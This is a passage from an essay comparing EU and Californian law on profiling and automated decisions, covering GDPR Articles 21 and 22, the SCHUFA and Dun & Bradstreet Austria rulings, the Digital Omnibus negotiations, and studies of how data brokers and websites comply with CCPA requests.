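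The explanation gives Dana a strong case. She can send the reviewer a second payslip to show that she earns about $4,900 every four weeks, and the reviewer must consider it. She can also ask the company to correct the figure in its records, so it does not count against her if she applies again.

Her case would be weaker if the software had made no factual mistake and she just thought 46 was too low. The reviewer must analyse the score, and people who see a recommendation tend to follow it, as the radiologists in the mammogram study did. The reviewer can be an employee of the company, perhaps the person who chose the cut-off. The rules on appeals do not expressly require the reviewer to give reasons for upholding a refusal, and they provide no second appeal.

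## What European law gives against profiling

The GDPR controls profiling in three ways. A company needs a legal basis before it processes anyone's personal data, so a landlord in Vienna would need one to score a rental applicant. People can object to some of that processing, and stricter rules apply when software alone makes an important decision about someone.

The GDPR defines profiling in nearly the same way as California, as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate or predict something about a person. But the definition has more effect in Europe because profiling counts as processing there, and most of the GDPR's duties apply to all processing. A company must therefore justify profiling someone even if it never uses the profile to make a decision.

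### A legal basis for every use

Article 6 of the GDPR lists six legal bases for processing personal data. Three of them (a legal obligation, protecting someone's life, and a public task) rarely help a company that wants to profile its customers. It normally relies on one of the others:

- consent, which people must give freely and can withdraw at any time
- a contract with the person, if the processing is necessary for it, as when a shop uses an address to deliver a parcel
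- the "legitimate interests" of the company or someone else, unless the person's own interests or rights override them

Relying on legitimate interests appeals to companies because they don't have to ask people for consent. A company must identify a lawful interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and weigh that interest against the effect on the people concerned, taking into account what they would reasonably expect. The company does this weighing itself, though a regulator or court can later reject its conclusion.

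The Court of Justice held in *KNLTB* (2024) that a purely commercial interest can be legitimate under this basis, but that the processing must be strictly necessary. The case concerned a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors, and the court pointed out that the association could have asked its members first. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), the court held that Facebook's users could not reasonably expect the company to use their data for personalised advertising without consent, even though the service was free.

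A shop can probably offer dog leads to someone who buys dog food without asking for consent, because the GDPR's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that explain its rules, accept that direct marketing may be a legitimate interest. The shop probably does need consent if it combines years of purchases with location data to predict which customers are about to divorce. Predictions about health usually need explicit consent. The ePrivacy Directive, a separate EU law, generally requires consent before a website stores or reads tracking cookies.

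### The right to object

Article 21 lets people object to profiling that a company bases on legitimate interests. They must give reasons based on their own situation. The company must then stop, unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests or it needs the data for a legal claim. A bank that profiles card payments to catch fraud could probably refuse most objections, but an app that predicts its users' movements would find it harder to refuse an objection from a woman hiding from a violent former partner.

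Under the GDPR, a person can object to being profiled for direct marketing without giving a reason. The company must then stop using their data for that purpose, including any related profiling, without exception. It must also tell them about this right clearly and separately from other information, no later than when it first contacts them.

Suppose a retailer predicts from a customer's purchases that she is about to move house, and emails her offers for furniture. If she objects, the retailer must stop sending the emails and making the predictions they are based on. It can keep her purchase records for refunds and accounts. It could probably also keep predicting how many sofas it will sell, as long as it doesn't use the result to market to her.

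Article 21 does not cover profiling based on consent or a contract. Someone who consented can withdraw consent, which has much the same effect as objecting. But a streaming service might argue that personal recommendations are part of what its subscribers pay for. If a court agreed, a subscriber who disliked being profiled might have to cancel the subscription to stop it.

### Decisions made by software alone

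Article 22 covers decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The recitals give as examples the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without any human involvement. Unlike California's rules, Article 22 has no closed list of fields, so it can cover an insurer that refuses a policy. Most adverts fall outside it, though European regulators say in their guidelines on profiling that an advert can have a significant effect, for example if it exploits someone's known weaknesses.

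A company may let software make such a decision only if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give her own view and contest the decision. A law that authorises the decision must contain suitable safeguards. The company may not base the decision on sensitive data, such as data about health or religion, unless the person has explicitly consented or a law allows it for reasons of substantial public interest.

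The GDPR doesn't define "solely". According to the regulators' guidelines, a decision still counts as solely automated if the human review is only a token one. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. California's test for human involvement is similar, but it is in binding regulations, while European courts can depart from the guidelines.

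Lawyers disagreed for years about whether Article 22 is a ban or a right that people have to invoke. Suppose a bank's software rejects 10,000 loan applications and 12 people complain. Under a ban, the bank would have needed one of the three exceptions for all 10,000 rejections, while under a right to invoke, it might owe something only to the 12 who complained.

The wording and position of Article 22 support the narrower reading, because it gives people "the right not to be subject to" such decisions and comes directly after the right to object. Luca Tosoni defended this reading in *The Right to Object to Automated Individual Decisions* (2021). The regulators treated the article as a ban in their guidelines, which makes better sense of the exceptions. People covered by the contract exception can already ask for a human to intervene, so the exception would make little difference if everyone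 else also had to ask. The Court of Justice settled the point in 2023, when it described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle that nobody has to invoke.

### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

The court said this in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit bureau, which calculates how likely people are to repay and sells the scores to banks and other companies. A lender refused a loan to a person the judgment calls OQ after SCHUFA supplied an unfavourable score. OQ asked SCHUFA to disclose the data behind the score and to erase some that OQ thought was wrong. SCHUFA disclosed the score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

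The data protection authority for the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA. OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision.

The Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 that a credit bureau makes an automated decision when it calculates a score, if another company "draws strongly" on that score to decide whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract (*SCHUFA Holding*, C-634/21). The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a probability, and the calculation was clearly automated. To conclude that the score had a significant effect, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score leads a bank to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

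The court was worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, a clerk's signature might take the loan outside Article 22 and free the bank from its duties under that article. The bank also couldn't explain the score, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. SCHUFA did know, but it would have had no duty to explain because it wouldn't have counted as making a decision.

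The "draws strongly" test is easier to apply to refusals than to loans in general. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, 100 of them with low scores. It refuses 97 of those 100, and 200 of the other 900 for reasons such as unstable income. Low scores account for only about a third of all refusals (97 of 297), but they almost always lead to refusal. The court's reasoning focused on applicants with low scores, so the bureau would probably have made a decision about them. The judgment gives no percentage, and the case would be much harder if the bank had refused only 60 of the 100.

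It is also unclear whether the ruling applies when a bank calculates the score itself and a clerk reviews it. The court's concern about a gap in protection is weaker here, because the bank has both the score and the formula. But the clerk may follow the score just as often as if an outside agency had supplied it. If the ruling applies, Article 22, unlike California's rules, covers some decisions that a person has properly reviewed.

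A credit bureau can still use the three exceptions. It usually has no contract with the borrower, but the contract exception refers to a contract between the person and "a" controller, which could be the bank. The exception for decisions authorised by law might have covered SCHUFA's scores, because Germany had a law on credit scoring. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that this law was compatible with the GDPR, and the Court of Justice left that question to the Wiesbaden court.

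### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what an explanation must contain

The GDPR requires a company to give people "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, both when it collects their data and later if they ask. Legal and technical writers have used such phrases in different ways. Kirat, Tambou and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems*, noted that the many European and French legal texts on explaining algorithms use their terms in more than one sense.

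The Court of Justice gave a clearer answer in February 2025 (*Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet had found that CK was not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic behind the check. A federal court later found that the company had not explained enough, but the Vienna authorities refused to enforce that ruling. CK challenged the refusal, and the court hearing the case asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose.

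The Court of Justice held that the company must explain, concisely and in a form the person can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data to reach the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that a company could explain how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. This is close to telling Dana that another $700 of monthly income would have changed her landlord's answer.

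The court linked the explanation to the right to contest a decision, which is hard to use without knowing the reasons for the decision. A general description of how credit scoring works would therefore not satisfy the ruling. But a company can probably still choose which of several possible changes to report, and could choose one that hides an embarrassing factor.

The ruling goes further than California's rules on trade secrets. A company that wants to withhold information must give the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person can see. The court also held that national law may not exclude access to trade secrets as a general rule, which Austrian law had done. In California, the business first decides what to withhold and must explain why. That decision gets an independent check only if the agency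 investigates or the Attorney General takes up the case.

### The Digital Omnibus and Article 22

Both rulings depend on articles that EU legislators may soon amend. On 19 November 2025 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The European Parliament's summary, *Simplification of the digital legislative framework (Digital Omnibus)*, gives an initial estimate that the package would save at least €1 billion a year. The Parliament and the Council of the European Union, in which the member states' governments vote, must agree before the package becomes law.

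The Commission proposed two changes to Article 22, which William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Key GDPR Proposals* (2025) sets beside the current text. One would replace the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a rule that a company may make such a decision "only where" an exception applies. The other would let a company use the contract exception "regardless of whether" a person could have made the decision instead.

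EDRi (2026), a network of European digital-rights groups, objected that the first change would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. This might matter in court, because judges usually read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly. But the practical difference looks small, because a rule that allows companies to do something only in three cases still forbids it in every other case, whether or not anyone complains.

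The second change is more important. Regulators now consider an automated decision necessary for a contract only if no less intrusive method would work as well. A small lender with 20 applications a day would struggle to meet that test, because an employee could read them all. Under the Commission's text, the lender would not have to show that it needed software. The contract exception could then cover almost any loan decision, because every lender has to decide whom to lend to. Applicants would keep the right to have a human intervene afterwards.

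Business supporters said the change would make the law clearer and stop regulators from reading Article 22 too strictly. They have a point that the current test is hard to apply, since a person could in theory make almost any decision if the company hired enough staff. But the change would go beyond fixing that problem by also helping companies that could easily afford human review.

### What the Council has changed

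EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early Council compromise that appeared to remove the Commission's changes to the structure of Article 22. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* called this an important step in the right direction but warned about other parts of the package.

The Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a later draft from May, again gives people "the right not to be subject to" automated decisions and repeats the safeguards and the limits on sensitive data. The dispute over necessity may have moved to the recitals. A recital in the Council's June draft, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), appears to keep the Commission's point that a company may use software to make a decision even if a person could make it. Recitals cannot override the articles, but courts use them to interpret unclear words such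 as "necessary". A lender could therefore get much of what the Commission offered without any change to the article.

The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that they had kept the GDPR's definition of personal data and added rules on pseudonymised data, but the article does not mention Article 22. The Council of the European Union's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), also leaves automated decisions out of its list of the main GDPR simplifications. These omissions suggest that member states did not see Article 22 as a major part of the reform. They probably kept the right in its familiar form, with at most a recital that makes the contract exception easier to use.

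Keeping the definition of personal data also matters for profiling. Under the Commission's proposal, information would not have been personal data for a company that had no reasonably likely means of identifying the person, even if another company could identify her. An advertising company with a detailed profile of "user1234" might have argued that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Council rejected this approach in its June note because whether data counted as personal would have depended on each company's ability to identify people.

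Companies that want to train AI systems did better, because the Council's drafts include a recital that training an AI system on personal data may be a legitimate interest. *AI* (2026), by the Austrian privacy group noyb, called the agreement a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The recital does not remove the duty to weigh people's interests, and the general right to object still applies. But a company that trains a model on its customers' records, for example to predict who will miss payments, could cite the recital in a dispute.

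### Access requests

The Omnibus would also affect how people find out about their profiles. A company can already refuse or charge for a request that is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The Commission wanted to extend this to access requests from people who abuse their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data". A company would also have needed only reasonable grounds to believe that a request was excessive.

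William Fry's lawyers expected many companies to welcome this change, particularly when someone requests data to prepare a lawsuit. Mondaq was more cautious, because a company would still have had to show some abuse. The change could still have hurt people like OQ and CK. Someone who wants to know why she was refused a loan may also be thinking of suing, and the bank could have argued that she was not really trying to protect her data.

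Workers also use access requests to learn how software manages them. The *Digitaler Omnibus* page of the German news site netzpolitik.org notes that Uber drivers have used such requests to defend their rights at work. It also reports a November 2026 study from the European Trade Union Institute, which concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Berjon opposed the change in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, arguing that new legal uncertainty would burden small companies most, while large ones could afford lawyers to deal with it.

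The Council's drafts require more proof. A company would have to show that the person had an "abusive intention", for example because she offered to withdraw the request in return for a benefit, or sent many near-identical requests only to cause harm. Repeated requests would not automatically be abusive. Some governments wanted to let companies rely on reasonable grounds for suspicion, but according to the June note, this would weaken people's rights and be inconsistent with the Court of Justice's latest rulings.

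One of the Council's examples of an abusive request is still vague. It covers requests made with the intention to "adversely affect a judicial procedure". This should not cover a person who asks for her score to support her own lawsuit, but a company losing that lawsuit might argue that it does.

### Parliament and the wider argument

The Parliament has not yet agreed its position. Rudl (2026), in *EU-Länder einig beim Daten-Omnibus*, expected it to do so in February 2027, after which it can start negotiating with the Council. That would miss EU leaders' target of reaching agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, and Germany wanted the Commission to study the likely effects first.

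Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*, a campaign-style website that scores each one. By its count, 248 amendments from the centre-right European People's Party would reduce privacy and 24 would increase it, while 8 from the Greens would reduce it and 25 would increase it. The site gives minor and major edits equal weight, so its totals are a rough guide at best. Still, they suggest that the largest group wants a more business-friendly text than the Council does, and Article 22 could change again.

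Business groups think the Council has already given up too much. *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*, from the Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv, called the Council's approach a step in completely the wrong direction. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) complained that the Council was shortening the articles, lengthening the recitals and leaving regulators to decide what the law means. This criticism is partly fair for Article 22, because a rule about necessity would be clearer in the article than in a recital. But the disputed recital would help companies rather than the regulators who have read the article strictly.

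### Two cases under both laws

Two hypothetical cases help show how European and Californian law differ. In the first, a large retailer profiles its shoppers to choose adverts for its own website and emails, and never passes their data to anyone. In the second, a bank buys a credit score for each personal loan applicant. A clerk signs every decision but nearly always refuses people with low scores.

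| Question | European Union | California |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Can the retailer build profiles without asking? | Sometimes, as a legitimate interest; tracking cookies and health predictions generally need consent | Usually, if it gives notice and the use is proportionate and fits what shoppers expect |
| Can a shopper stop the profiling? | Yes, by objecting to direct marketing | No, though she can limit the use of sensitive data |
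| Do the rules on automated decisions cover the adverts? | Rarely, because few adverts have a significant effect | No, the rules exclude advertising |
| Is the credit score itself a decision? | Yes, because the bank draws strongly on it | No, only the bank's own decision could count |
| Does the clerk's signature matter? | Not for the score | Only if she properly reviews each case, and federal law usually exempts the data anyway |
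| Who explains a refusal? | The credit bureau on request, and the bank under EU credit rules | The bank, under federal law |

European and Californian law differ most in the retailer's case. A European shopper can end the profiling by sending one message, without giving a reason, while a Californian can stop the retailer from selling her profile but not from using it to advertise to her.

The gap is smaller for the loan, mainly because of laws other than the GDPR and the CCPA. Under the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act, an American lender must give a rejected applicant the main reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. If the lender used a credit score, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to disclose the score and its key factors. Under the GDPR, a European borrower would have to ask the credit bureau for an explanation. But the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive,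 which member states were due to apply from 20 November 2026, also lets borrowers ask the lender for an explanation and a human review whenever a credit check involves automated processing. That is broader than Article 22, which covers only decisions based solely on automated processing.

### Is European law stricter?

European law has a stricter basic rule than Californian law. A European company must justify profiling before it starts, while a Californian business can generally begin and wait for someone to object. The GDPR also covers many more organisations. A letting agency with five employees must comply, as must a welfare office that scores claimants for fraud risk, though national law may authorise some of what the office does. Neither would normally be a business under the CCPA.

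Breaking the law can also have heavier consequences in Europe. Regulators can fine a company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for violating the main rules. People can sue for damage that unlawful profiling causes them, whereas Californians can sue under the CCPA only over certain data breaches. Discrimination law may widen the gap. Kirat and colleagues found that claimants can make an initial case more easily in Europe than under American federal law, which requires them to identify the rule or practice that caused the disparity. This is difficult when the practice is a model that nobody outside the company can inspect.

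California requires more than European law in some areas. Both laws require companies to tell people about automated decisions in advance, but California's notice must be prominent and explain how to opt out or appeal. A European company can put the equivalent information in a long privacy notice. California's rules also specify what a human reviewer must know and do, while European companies have to work this out from guidelines and court rulings. Finally, California requires businesses to send the regulator summaries of their risk assessments. European companies must assess high-risk profiling too, but they have to consult the regulator only if they can't reduce a high risk.

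Browser signals are the clearest example. From January 2027, browsers must offer Californians an opt-out signal, which businesses already have to obey. Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object by automated means, and a Berlin court ruled in 2023 that LinkedIn could not tell users it ignored the "Do Not Track" setting in their browsers. But the GDPR doesn't require browsers to offer such a setting, and European websites have no common standard to follow. The Commission's Omnibus proposal would make most websites respect choices that people set once, with an exception for news media. Berjon considered this one of the proposal's best ideas. According to Rudl, the Council rejected the idea and instead planned to stop websites from repeating a cookie request for four months after someone answers it.

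Websites must get Europeans' consent before using tracking cookies, so Europeans should need such signals less. But many people click "accept" to make the banner go away, as Alastair Mactaggart predicted when he chose an opt-out for California. A Californian who turns on a signal once may therefore face less tracking across websites than a European who accepts every banner, even though the European has the stronger right.

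Slow enforcement narrows the gap further. Privacy campaigners complained about personalised advertising on Facebook and Instagram on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply. Their owner, now called Meta, argued that the advertising was necessary for its contract with users. Ireland's regulator rejected this argument and fined the company €390 million in January 2023, more than four and a half years after the complaints. Meta then relied on legitimate interests for several months before turning to consent. From November 2023 it offered European users a choice between agreeing to personalised adverts and paying for a subscription. The GDPR did eventually force Meta to change its legal basis, but the company profiled its users throughout the dispute.

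## Whether individual rights can restrain profiling

The CCPA leaves most of the work of restraining profiling to individuals. A business tells people what it collects, and they decide whether to see their data, delete it or refuse its sale. This can only limit profiling if four things are true:

1. People learn that companies profile them.
2. Enough of them use their rights.
3. Companies comply.
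4. One person's refusal prevents the harm that profiling would do to her.

Even modest failures at each step leave few people protected. Suppose half of consumers learned that a company profiled them, a tenth of those sent a request, and the company handled half of the requests properly. Only one consumer in 40 would get what she asked for, and she would benefit only if her refusal made a difference.

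### What people can learn about their profiles

In 2021 Chen and colleagues showed Californians extracts from real privacy policies and asked how likely various uses of their data were. Participants struggled because the policies were inconsistently worded and because they did not know what the CCPA means by terms such as "sale" and "service provider". The researchers also cited an older estimate that a typical internet user would need 244 hours a year, or about 40 minutes a day, to read the policies of the sites she visits.

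Notices have become fuller since then. *PrivAudit* (Dawoud, Krishnamurthy and Aggarwal, 2026) used language models to check 933 website policies against the CCPA's requirements, and the models agreed with human reviewers 97% of the time. Of the sites that the law covers, 77% described a way to opt out and 86% described the right to delete, compared with 57% and 69% of the sites it does not cover. Only 29% of the covered sites mentioned the GPC browser signal. Covered companies tend to be larger, which may explain part of the gap. But 43% of the sites outside the law also mentioned the CCPA, so comparing the two groups could also understate the law's effect.

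A fuller notice still helps only those who read it, and it normally lists kinds of data, not the labels a company has attached to a particular person. People have to ask the company to see their own labels. *Consumer Beware! Exploring Data Brokers' CCPA Compliance*, by van Kempen, Bagayatkar and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine (2025), describes a test of such requests. One researcher, a California resident, asked each data broker on the state's register for the information it held. Of the 259 that answered, only 22 sent anything, and five of those sent little more than the details in the request. Two brokers had wrongly inferred that the researcher was Hispanic or spoke Spanish.

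Most of the others replied that they had no data. The researchers could not check whether this was true, and brokers do not have to disclose information that counts as publicly available.

The assumption that people learn about profiling is therefore only partly true. A careful reader can usually find out that a company collects and sells data, but not what it has predicted about her. The notices that businesses must give from January 2027 will help people facing decisions about matters such as jobs and housing, but not a shopper whose supermarket estimates how much she would pay for coffee.

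### How many people use their rights

Data brokers have to publish how many requests they receive. *Let My Data Go*, a second study from Irvine (van Kempen, Tsudik and colleagues, 2026), added up the brokers' most recent figures and put the 2024 totals at 99 million opt-outs, 58 million deletion requests and 4 million access requests.

These are counts of requests, not people. If everyone who opted out had written to all 535 brokers then registered, 99 million requests would have come from about 185,000 people. The true number is probably higher, because many people contact just a few brokers. But brokers may count requests from outside California, which has about 39 million residents.

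The totals are also unreliable. Gueorguieva, King and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Without Remedy*, collected figures from the websites of all 522 brokers registered in 2025. Their averages imply a similar number of opt-outs, about 119 million, but only about 11 million deletions. Nearly half of the brokers published no figures at all. Among the rest, the median broker received 3,268 requests in a year, while one received 29.6 million.

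Ordinary companies do not seem to receive many requests either. Gueorguieva and her colleagues looked up 20 businesses among the 1,000 most visited websites and found a median of 20,733 requests a year. Some businesses had received fewer than 1,000.

The effort involved explains much of this. In the two Irvine studies, researchers spent about 10 hours sending access requests to 454 brokers, 20 hours sending opt-outs to 358 and 25 hours sending deletion requests to 322. Two computer science students, who were probably faster than most people would be, sent the opt-outs and deletion requests. Their times do not include reading the replies.

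Few people use these rights, but that does not prove they are content to be profiled. In 2021, Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps. By most estimates, a majority of users refused, which took only a tap. An advertising trade group's tool that sends opt-outs to many companies at once may have had a similar but smaller effect. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that brokers listed in the tool received 58% more opt-outs on average than other brokers, though the listed brokers may differ in other ways.

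California's deletion platform, DROP, makes it much easier to send deletion requests to data brokers, but it had received roughly 450,000 requests by early August 2026. If each came from a different person, that is just over 1% of the state's population. There seems to be no reliable count of how many Californians send opt-out signals through their browsers. The California Privacy Protection Agency has ordered Hertz to publish how many of its opt-outs arrive that way, which should give a first indication.

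Requests help the people who send them if the companies comply. But when only 1% of people use their rights, that is far too few to make profiling unprofitable, so for now individual rights do not restrain companies. Browser signals are most likely to change that.

### Whether websites respect a refusal

The first checks on compliance were small. Nguyen and Husain (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the Implementation of the California Consumer Privacy Act*, reviewed the privacy notices of just over a dozen large organisations and sent some of them test requests. Google, Facebook and Amazon let people see and delete their data but offered no way to opt out of its sale, saying they did not sell it.

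Researchers now use automated browsers to test thousands of sites. For *One String to Rule Them All*, Aziz and Wilson (2026) visited 7,896 popular websites from Californian internet addresses between August and November 2025. Many sites record a visitor's choice in a short code that advertising companies can read. The advertising industry has designed two formats for this code and is phasing out the older one.

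When the browser sent GPC, 46.6% of the 1,310 sites using the older format recorded an opt-out, as did 47.2% of the 1,092 sites using the newer one. Results for the newer format seem to have improved a great deal, since another team had found correct codes on only 15% of sites in April 2024. For the older format, earlier studies had reported rates from 12.5% to 50%, but they used different samples, so it is hard to see a trend.

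Recording a refusal does little if advertisers never receive it, and on ordinary visits to sites that used the codes, 82.7% of the advertisers never received one. Aziz and Wilson also tried three ways of opting out and counted how many tracking pixels the sites still loaded. Depending on the method, 57% to 64% of sites loaded fewer pixels and 5% to 7% stopped loading them. About a third loaded as many as before or more. Some of this is lawful, because a site may keep sending data to a service provider, but the researchers could not tell how much without seeing the contracts.

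In 2025, sites passed refusals to advertisers less reliably when a visitor's browser sent the signal than when she used the site's own consent tool, even though the browser signal took the least effort. These results weaken the hope that browser signals will solve the problem.

Dawoud and colleagues measured cookies instead of codes. On 602 covered sites, GPC reduced tracking cookies by 55%, but those set by third parties by only 41%. Of the sites whose policies promised to honour the signal, 39% set just as many advertising cookies with it as without it. The CCPA does not ban cookies, so this does not prove that those sites broke the law, but an investigator could usefully start with them.

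### Whether data brokers answer

Brokers did worse than websites in some respects. In the access study, van Kempen and colleagues started with all 543 registered brokers and excluded 89, mostly because of duplicate entries, broken websites or missing contact details. Of the remaining 454, 195 (43%) never answered. Six brokers asked for the researcher's full social security number, and four of them then did not reply. One broker that did reply disclosed seven of the eight characters of a housemate's driving licence number.

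One researcher sent all the requests, so another person might have had different results. The study also left out brokers that had illegally failed to register, which are unlikely to be more careful than registered brokers.

For the follow-up in late 2025, the Irvine team invented two people. The first, a man, asked brokers to delete his data, and only 97 of 322 told him what had happened to his request. Some of the others may have counted an on-screen confirmation as an answer. A few brokers said they had deleted his data, although he did not exist. When the second, a woman, asked to opt out, 22% of 358 brokers tried to verify her identity, which the rules forbid. Three brokers started sending marketing emails to the invented people. Since there was no real data to delete or stop selling, van Kempen and colleagues could test how brokers handled requests but not whether they carried them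 out.

Gueorguieva and her colleagues examined the request pages of 250 brokers and weighted the results to represent all 522. They estimated that 43% of brokers gave people no way to use at least one of their rights. One opt-out required eight CAPTCHA puzzles in a row. Brokers that received few requests were three times as likely to omit options for some rights (55% against 18%). Small brokers may not have bothered to build a proper process, or the missing options may have kept the number of requests low.

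Brokers that publish their numbers report fulfilling more than 80% of most kinds of request, and half of the brokers that answered the Irvine access requests did so within six days. Brokers seem either to have a working process or to ignore the law.

The assumption that companies comply is partly true. Roughly half of the websites and brokers passed the researchers' simplest tests, and *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes compliance with Global Privacy Control (GPC) as improving slowly. But the researchers tested companies only from outside, so they could not tell whether a company had deleted a score it had calculated itself.

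### Fines, orders and the first audit

Regulators have brought many more cases since the Sephora settlement of 2022.

| Company | Date | Amount | What the case concerned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tractor Supply | September 2025 | $1.35 million | Ineffective opt-outs, and job applicants not told of their rights |
| Ford | February 2026 | $375,703 | Unnecessary steps in its opt-out process |
| PlayOn Sports | February 2026 | $1.10 million | Privacy violations by a ticketing company for school sports |
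| General Motors | May 2026 | $12.75 million | Sharing of data from connected cars |
| Lyft | October 2026 | $1.8 million | No way to opt out of sales inside its app |
| Federal Express | November 2026 | $2.975 million | A false statement that it did not sell or share data, and ignored browser signals |
| Hertz | November 2026 | $1.55 million | Ignored browser signals and a needlessly difficult opt-out |
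| Filson | November 2026 | $217,987 | Systemic failures in its online sale and sharing of data |

The Attorney General brought the Lyft case (California Attorney General, *Privacy Rights Can’t Be Left in the Rearview*, 2026) and joined the agency in the case against General Motors. The agency brought the other cases.

Several of these cases match what researchers found. According to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Federal Express to Change Practices and Pay Close to $3 Million Fine* (2026), Federal Express's web form for privacy requests did not apply to its online trackers. The cookie controls meant to cover the trackers did not work properly, so a customer could have used both the form and the controls and still been tracked.

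The fines are small for companies of this size. FedEx took in about $88 billion in its 2025 financial year, so it took in the amount of its fine in less than 20 minutes. The accompanying orders probably matter more. Federal Express and Hertz must list their tracking tools and test their opt-outs every quarter. Filson, a clothing retailer that said it could not pay a multi-million-dollar fine, must stop all device-based sales and sharing of Californians' data with advertising technology companies until it can certify that it complies.

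The California Privacy Protection Agency has pursued data brokers mainly for failing to register. Its *Board decisions* page lists 12 entries between September 2025 and August 2026, nine of which involve the Delete Act. One broker paid $36,400 for registering late, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Keeps Regulatory Heat On Data Brokers*. Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker* describes another case, in which an Iowa company allegedly failed to register and demanded unnecessary information from people who wanted to opt out.

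The agency had counted 17 actions against unregistered brokers by November 2026. But about 470 of the 522 brokers that Gueorguieva and her colleagues examined had not met all their reporting duties, so a broker that ignores those duties has had little reason to expect a penalty.

As the regulators describe them, these cases concern disclosures to other companies, faulty opt-outs and missing notices, not predictions that a company makes for its own use. An audit could examine those predictions. A courier may not know that an app predicts how little she will work for, and so may never complain, but auditors can ask the company directly. In July 2026 the agency announced its first audit of a whole sector, covering transport, delivery and other gig-work platforms, according to Law360's *Calif. Privacy Agency Targets Gig Economy In Inaugural Audit*. It is looking at how the platforms handle workers'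 data as well as customers'. No findings appear to be public yet.

### When a refusal changes nothing

Several legal scholars have argued that a person's refusal often does not prevent the harm from profiling, even when a company fully respects it, because companies can learn about that person from data about others. If they are right, better enforcement would not help in those cases.

Suppose a shop has records of 10,000 customers, of whom 200 are pregnant. It finds that 150 of the 250 customers who bought a certain mix of lotion and vitamins were pregnant. From then on, it assumes that anyone who buys the mix has a 60% chance of being pregnant. The table shows what happens if some customers keep their records out of this calculation.

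| Who refuses | Buyers of the mix left in the data | Of whom expecting | Estimated chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | 250 | 150 | 60% |
| One expecting customer | 249 | 149 | 59.8% |
| A random tenth of all customers | 225 | 135 | 60% |
| A random nine-tenths of all customers | 25 | 15 | 60% |

The single customer's refusal changes the estimate by a fifth of a percentage point. If she buys the mix again next year, the shop will conclude practically the same thing about her as if she had never refused. If nine-tenths of customers refuse, the estimate stays about the same, but its typical error rises from 3 percentage points to about 10. The shop needs a reasonable sample, and it doesn't matter much which customers are in it.

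Differential privacy is a guarantee that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a small factor, written e^ε. With ε at 0.1, a result that would have a 50% chance without that person's data has at most about a 55% chance with it. Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth explain the limits of this guarantee in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014). A study that shows smoking causes cancer may lead an insurer to charge a smoker more, whether or not he took part in it. The guarantee protects him from being exposed by taking part because his data has little effect on the results, but this also means that withholding his data would not have kept his premium down.

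In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), Salomé Viljoen distinguished the "vertical" relation between a person and the company that collects her data from the "horizontal" relations among people whom the data connects through a shared feature. Privacy law mostly regulates the vertical relation. In the shop's case, data from 250 customers let the shop make inferences about every future buyer of lotion and vitamins, and those buyers had no say in it. Viljoen concluded that stronger individual control, or paying people for their data, would not fix this, and that societies should decide democratically what data companies may collect and for what purposes.

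California voters did decide democratically when they passed Proposition 24, but they used that decision largely to give each person more choices, which is the approach Viljoen criticised.

Alicia Solow-Niederman made a related argument in *Information Privacy and the Inference Economy* (2022). Privacy law assumes that a person can protect herself by controlling what she discloses. But in what Solow-Niederman calls an inference economy, machine learning lets organisations combine data that seems harmless, much of it from other people, into predictions about her. Solow-Niederman wants the law to focus less on the moment when someone hands over her data and more on who has the power to make such predictions.

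In *The Limitations of Privacy Rights* (2023), Daniel Solove argued that rights put too much of the burden on individuals, who lack the time and expertise to manage their data at hundreds of organisations. The 55 hours the Irvine researchers spent filling in forms support his point about time. He also argued that people's data is too interconnected for separate choices to protect it. Solove did not want to abolish privacy rights, but he thought they could play only a supporting part.

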